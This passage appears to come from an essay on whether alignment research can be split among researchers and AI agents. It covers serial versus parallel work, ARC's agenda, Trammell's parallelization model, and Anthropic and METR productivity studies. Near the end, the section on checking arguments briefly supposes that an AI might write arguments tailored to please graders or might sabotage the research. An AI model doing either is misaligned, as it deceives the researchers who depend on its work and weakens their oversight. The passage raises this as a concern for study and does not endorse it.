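Some discoveries also seem to take longer. In one project that Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two exploring what a model's "Assistant" persona was, without a precise goal. They found that the largest pattern of variation in their measurements seemed to correspond to the persona. They could only then set objective tests, such as whether strengthening this pattern made the model harder to manipulate. Lindsey finds such tests useful at the end of a project but not particularly helpful along the way.

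*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents Lindsey's team as unusually successful at open-ended work, and attributes this partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which few researchers have. That may be right, but neither team has compared how often long and short explorations succeed.

The simplest methods may also become less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had also shifted away from fully decomposing models, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can increasingly reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Researchers who can no longer rely on written reasoning will have to look at internal activity more often, and may have more to keep in mind.

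### When there is nothing to run

An interpretability researcher who forgets a detail can rerun the experiment. Some theorists have a similar check, as when ARC compares its mathematical estimates with the results of sampling. But no experiment can settle what it means for a mind to have values. A theorist working on a question like that has to keep the argument in mind, including its definitions, its steps and the objections the theorist has to answer.

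Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, thinks alignment is exceptionally hard mainly because minds are big, complex and interdependent, and have aspects that people don't yet know how to think about. He therefore wants researchers to discuss minds "directly at their level". He thinks that if they restrict themselves to neat empirical or mathematical questions, they will only be searching where it is easy to look, rather than where the answers are likely to be.

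This makes starting small risky. A prototype that solves part of a programming problem is still a program, and its author can learn from running it, but a simplified mind may lack whatever makes real minds hard to align. tsvibt gives the example of someone who thinks at length about a chess-playing AI and later realizes it was too unlike a mind to be very relevant.

His answer is for researchers to zoom in on details, because that is how people think, but repeatedly zoom out to ask what a solution would need and what confuses them most. The answers to these larger questions will be less certain, but he recommends asking them early because a wrong assumption does more damage the longer it lasts. Graham's programmer can keep just the top layer of a program in mind because the lower layers already work, whereas a theorist often doesn't yet know what the layers are.

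tsvibt also recommends a game called Builder/Breaker, in which a researcher proposes a way to build safe AI and then looks for the fundamental reason it can't work. He thinks people should do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. Beginners should mainly use full proposals, because those who work only on components won't learn about "shell games". He presumably means proposals in which every part leaves the hard problem to some other part. A full proposal can still fit in one head if it is rough enough, so the exercise sacrifices detail to keep the whole in view.

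When a proposal fails, he advises researchers to generalize boldly, for instance by claiming that no proposal can work unless it has a certain feature, and then to attack that claim too. One general reason for failure is also much easier to remember than the details of five failed proposals, though he doesn't mention this advantage.

tsvibt says openly that he offers this advice without evidence, and that his only credentials are about a decade of trying to solve the problem and some mentoring whose success he can't judge. He is also dismissive of most current work. In the comments he compares the field to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon, with most researchers drawing neater sketches of it. Some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. Nanda and his colleagues have the opposite worry, that basic science without clear milestones is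 like "fumbling in the dark".

They disagree mainly about whether today's models are a good test of ideas meant for much more capable ones. If they are, short feedback loops will catch mistakes that a theorist might otherwise miss for years. If they aren't, researchers could pass every test and still be working on the wrong problem.

In *Research productivity tip*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) describes a less demanding way to keep the whole problem in view. He pictures his work as a stack of goals. The top goal is a good future for life, and the bottom one might be to spend a morning reading about the nucleus incertus, a small brain region. He found that he drifted towards the bottom, so he began holding a weekly "Solve The Whole Problem Day", when he leaves the details alone, questions his assumptions and looks for things he has missed.

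This takes up to a fifth of the working week, and Byrnes's only evidence that it is worthwhile is his own experience. He usually chooses Friday, which saves time reloading the problem into his head, just as scheduling a meeting at the end of the day does.

### Einstein's ten years

Some commenters on *The field of AI alignment*, a postmortem by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, think theory needs far more than a regular day for large questions. Wentworth wanted to recruit people with the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. One commenter thought other qualities mattered more, especially a willingness to stay confused. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of special relativity to the finished theory, and the commenter said he nearly gave up many times, including in the last week. The commenter added that many great scientists were obsessed, thinking about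 the problem night and day, even in the shower. This is close to Graham's claim about the top idea in one's mind.

Another participant suspected survivorship bias, since plenty of people may be obsessed with the wrong things and nobody hears about them. He also doubted that people could usefully cultivate an obsession. Others raised the practical problem that funders can hardly tell good work from bad if for years it produces nothing they can recognize.

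Another reply questioned whether Einstein worked largely alone, since he sent more than 14,500 letters in his lifetime and received more than 16,200, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him with general relativity. Someone who had read a summary of that episode noted that Einstein seemed to have the right geometry a day after asking for help.

Einstein's letters are weak evidence about how he made his discoveries. The commenter who gave the totals didn't know how many letters were technical, and the totals include the decades when Einstein was famous. Spread over fifty adult years, 14,500 letters come to fewer than one a day. Letters can also wait until evening, so even someone who writes many of them can work for long stretches without interruption.

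Grossmann's help is better evidence, but it was with a different theory. It came in 1912, seven years after Einstein published special relativity, so it can't show how he worked during the ten years the first commenter had in mind. Einstein did have help in those years too, since his 1905 paper thanks his friend Michele Besso for assistance and valuable suggestions.

These cases show that a person can be confused for years and still succeed, so a theorist with no results after two years hasn't necessarily failed. To know how often this happens, we would also have to count the people who spent ten years on a problem and found nothing, and few biographies are written about them. Obsession may also be partly a result of progress, if people find it easier to stay absorbed in a problem they are making progress on. And Einstein could check his ideas against well-tested laws of electricity and magnetism,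 while many alignment theorists have nothing comparable.

The history of general relativity also shows that one person can pass a clearly specified part of a hard problem to another. Einstein could ask Grossmann for a geometry because he had already worked out what it had to do. Grossmann found it quickly, but Einstein did not reach the correct equations until November 1915, three years later.

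## Dividing research among people and AI agents

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known mainly for alignment theory, used a hypothetical example to illustrate how some research won't go faster with more people. In his example, making a very capable AI safe takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in parallel in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available.

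If such an AI is 26 years away, four people can work on the long pieces at once and finish with a year to spare. Suppose somebody's research completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work but also brings the AI forward by two years. Nine-tenths of the work is finished, but the long pieces still take 25 years and only 24 remain. Soares was answering researchers who admitted that their work made AI more capable but thought it helped alignment more, and in his model that tradeoff can be fatal.

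The result depends on how long the longest piece takes. If it took 20 years, losing two years out of 26 would do no harm, and gaining 900 person-years would be well worth it. Soares invented the figures to illustrate his point and says his real picture is more complicated, so the model shows only that lost time can matter more than gained labour, not that it does in practice.

His rule of thumb is that research is more parallelizable the closer it comes to observing how current systems behave, since many people can observe at once. With good enough interpretability tools, he can imagine an army of researchers studying a single AI mind. Theory work is more serial because it needs the right concepts. He thinks fields like mathematics and physics often develop around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation has learned enough to see the problem and is young enough to look at it differently.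 If alignment needed three such changes of concepts, five years would not be enough time, however many people worked on it.

Different people can do successive steps of serial work like this, though each step has to wait for the one before it. Graham argues that the parts of an idea must be in one head at the same time, which could be true even of an idea that takes an afternoon. Theory work may have both constraints, which is worse than having either alone, because each new person has to learn what the last one knew. If five people work in turn on a 25-year piece, and each newcomer spends a year catching up, the work takes 29 years and misses Soares's deadline. If newcomers catch up while their predecessors are still working, it can still be done in 25.

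### Researchers who don't stack

Soares came closer to Graham's view in 2023, when he wrote that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. He had noticed that skilled newcomers with their own vision nearly always set off in a new direction. Neither Christiano's research nor that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, helped the other, and John Wentworth's arrival didn't speed up either of them. A leader might find one or two people who saw the problem the same way and, with other support, go about twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to share a direction, and had failed.

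He attributes this to the size of the space they are searching. Few people have an intuition that can guide them through it, and those who do rarely share the same one. In the extreme case, every approach would work but take 30 years, so adding people could not bring success sooner than 30 years after the first person started.

Some readers replied that separate paths are less of a handicap if nobody knows how long each one is, because more attempts make an early success more likely. If the time each project takes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years, the first of *n* independent projects finishes after 30/*n* years on average. With ten projects, that is three years, the same time ten people would need if they could divide the work of one 30-year project perfectly.

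But an exponential distribution implies that a project is as likely to succeed in its first year as in its thirtieth, if it hasn't succeeded by then. This is implausible for work that needs long preparation. If each project instead takes 20 years plus an exponentially distributed time that averages ten years, the first success will come after an average of 21 years with ten projects and 20.1 years with a hundred. Running more independent projects at once shortens the random part of the wait but not the 20-year minimum.

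Having many researchers also helps if most approaches lead nowhere. Twenty independent attempts with a 5% chance each have a 64% chance of producing at least one success, even if the researchers never cooperate. Graham suggests that a market might combine people's efforts without treating them as interchangeable. Someone still has to recognize the attempt that worked, which can be hard in theoretical work.

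Other readers thought the researchers were more of a problem than the subject. Academics usually have to build on earlier work to get published, whereas alignment forums reward people for inventing their own framework. Good researchers may also be poor managers. One reader who had worked in academia guessed that only one in 200 to 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would see a new problem similarly enough, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, probably with no such match. A hundred form 4,950 pairs, which gives about 5 to 25 matches. If that guess is roughly right, a larger field should contain many good partnerships, though perhaps no good team of fifty.

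On the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2018, Christiano described a more radical way to divide hard thinking. Ought, a non-profit whose board he sat on, was studying how to break a difficult task into pieces so simple that nobody working on one needs to understand the whole, and how to recombine the answers. If a hundred people could do research this way, they wouldn't need Graham's "one big brain". Christiano presented this as an open question that would take a lot of work to settle. Somebody also has to choose the pieces, and choosing them well may require much of the understanding that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

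### What ARC can hand out

Some of ARC's theoretical work is already easy to divide. One of its researchers calls the work on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights "extremely parallelizable". Each kind of computation needs its own method, so one academic could take transformers, the design behind today's language models, another could take Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a third could take a system from condensed matter physics. Each already knows the mathematics of their system, and they share the clear target of doing at least as well as sampling. Einstein could give his geometry problem to Grossmann for much the same reason.

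A second part of the work is not ready to give to outsiders, who would need too much background to help. The estimators usually assume random inputs from a known distribution, but ARC cares most about the inputs people will actually give a powerful model. Within a few months, this went from a problem ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions. The researcher doesn't think the need for so much background is inherent, and expects that with some effort ARC could separate out pieces for academics.

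ARC also has to decide what a model should be aligned to and express this as a mathematical function that scores the model's behaviour. For example, the function should reward an AI for making the world better, as the user would eventually judge it, but not for influencing that judgement. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. Few people can work on it, because it requires understanding well how ARC's methods would work and knowing the rest of the field reasonably well. He hopes to learn enough to start on it himself.

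Two specialists who each had half of this knowledge might manage it by talking to each other. But if the idea they need depends on seeing how the halves fit together, one of them will have to learn the other's half, as Graham would expect.

ARC can't hand some of its problems to others because nobody can state them precisely yet. For instance, ARC would like to detect when a model does well for the wrong reasons, but no one has turned this into a well-defined conjecture. The estimators grew out of similarly loose ideas, and the principle that now guides them was only about a year old when the researcher wrote. A few people had to find a good way to pose the problem before many could work on it. This is one researcher's view of one small organization, but it suggests that Graham's argument fits the start of theoretical work better than its later stages.

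### A million AI researchers

Limits on dividing research will matter much more if companies can run millions of AI researchers. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the usual economic models leave these limits out. A factory with twice the inputs can make at least twice as much by doing everything twice, but a second copy of the same research paper is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and somebody can combine the results.

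The standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell instead limits useful research effort to the smaller of two quantities: the effort available, and the effort that current "parallelization technology" can absorb. This technology includes whatever helps people or agents divide, coordinate and combine their work, such as software for running teams of agents. Once AI can do all AI research, better AI produces more and better researchers, and what happens next depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

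- If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the limit makes no difference, and progress accelerates as the standard models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technological frontier advances, there is still an explosion of progress, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

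Part of the limit comes from experiments, because some steps must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. The rest comes from coordination, because researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and fit them together. Human teams reach this limit early. Kuhn, for example, reached it when he could no longer follow more than about ten people in detail.

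Unlike Graham's programmers, AI agents can be copied with the same weights and context, so once one agent has loaded a problem, a thousand copies can start with it already loaded. Trammell expects that automation could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

Copies of the same AI model share its blind spots. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If twenty copies each have a 5% chance of solving a problem but tend to fail for the same reason, the chance that at least one succeeds stays close to 5%, instead of rising to 64% as it would for independent attempts. Developers may eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but Trammell says they are much less varied today.

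He does not predict which of the three cases will occur, because hardly anyone has studied the question. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate work. The result might not apply to theory, where there is often no score to improve. If research on AI capabilities divides more easily than alignment theory, adding agents would speed it up more, which is the exchange Soares warned about.

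### Code one has only read

Even when agents can divide the work, someone may need to understand what they produce. Programmers who use agents read a lot of code they didn't write, and Graham thought programmers could never understand code written by others as well as their own.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude, the company's AI, in about 60% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. But more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to clean up its code and partly because it took extra effort to understand code they hadn't written. One person explained that when you track down a hard bug yourself, you build a model of how the system works by reading a lot that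 has nothing to do with the bug, but that you learn less with Claude because it goes straight to the problem.

AI can also make it easier to load a program into one's head. In the same survey, 42% of respondents used Claude every day to help them understand existing code. Respondents also liked to give it parts that were well separated from the rest, much as Graham recommends giving each programmer a separate component. They were employees describing their own company's product under their own names, and the models they used are now well out of date.

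Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers built two features with a Python library they didn't know, then took a quiz to test their understanding of it. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for those who coded by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill that a person checking an agent's code needs most.

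How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four participants left all the coding to it, and belonged to a set of users who averaged below 40%. Two others also had it write their code, but then asked questions until they understood the result, and they did well. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so differences between the people may explain the result. Still, it suggests that Graham slightly overstates the difference between writing code and reading it. Reading can produce good understanding if the reader works hard enough at it, but an assistant makes it easy to skip that work.

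### How much faster the work goes

Poorer understanding might be acceptable if agents sped up research enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They knew their projects well, so they probably had less to gain from help than someone new to the code.

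METR (2026) then repeated the trial, starting in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI appeared to save the original group 18% of their time and the new developers 4%, although both estimates are uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something unrelated while an agent was running.

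One member of METR's technical staff has organized his working day around dividing work among AI agents. METR analyzed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven employees working with the coding agent Claude Code. He ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for his colleagues. He often kept more than ten windows open to watch them, and he switched frequently between projects. Before starting an agent, he wrote a detailed plan and instructions for verifying the work, so that it could sometimes run by itself for one to three hours or more. An AI judge estimated that his tasks would have taken an experienced engineer nearly 12 times as long without AI.

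This way of working, with its detailed plans and constant switching, is almost the opposite of Graham's method, though the long hours are similar. The man used Claude Code for more than 11 hours on an average active day. Someone who works like this mainly has to keep plans and checks in mind. That is enough as long as the checks catch the mistakes that matter, but METR didn't measure how well the man understood what his agents had built.

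METR treats its figure as an upper limit on the real gain, partly because people give agents work they would otherwise have skipped. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate was that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

The time people spend thinking also limits the gain from agents. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes for four hours with an agent that makes coding four times as fast, then spends four hours in meetings. The researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times. But this assumes that four times as much code needs no more discussion. If every piece of code still needs the same discussion, the old day's work takes five hours, one coding and four in meetings. That is a gain of 1.6 times, and even an instant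 agent could only double the output. Deciding what an experiment means is probably more like the discussion than the coding.

### Checking arguments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers which kinds of alignment research people could safely hand to AI. He expects people to judge an agent's empirical work about as well as they judge biology or physics, because they can test its predictions. Mathematical work can also be checked reliably. Conceptual research, such as a theory of agency or a plan that nobody can try out yet, often can't be tested or checked in these ways, so people judge it by thinking and arguing, without finding out whether they were right.

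Alignment researchers have to judge a colleague's conceptual work in the same way as an AI's, but they usually know something about the process behind the colleague's work and can be fairly sure the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. An AI may have learned to produce arguments that please whoever grades them, or in the worst case may be sabotaging the research, so its readers have to rely more on the argument itself. Researchers already disagree about which human work is good, and it is unclear whose standards an AI should meet.

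Graham's point about reading makes it harder to divide research between people and AI agents. To find a subtle flaw, readers have to hold an argument in their heads well enough to change its parts and see what fails. If that takes two days, one person can check about 125 arguments in a working year, and a large group of agents could write that many in an afternoon. Dividing the checking, as Ought hoped to do, may not solve this. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of ordinary online workers could judge a new piece of string theory, even if it were split into small pieces and they could listen to AIs debate it. But he thinks it should be much easier to check work at the level of the best human experts than work far beyond it.

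Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic. Agents could first do a huge amount of empirical research on ways of checking AI, including interpretability that helps people tell when to trust a model. He suspects that people can build AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best humans without a major conceptual advance that can't be tested. Such AI could then help with the remaining conceptual work. Soares thinks the conceptual work is the bottleneck. If he is right, agents will be easiest to trust with work that people could already divide among themselves. ARC's estimators are an example, since anyone can compare them with sampling. Deciding what to align a model to is much less suitable for agents, because few people know enough to judge their answers and ARC expects to wait years before it can test any.
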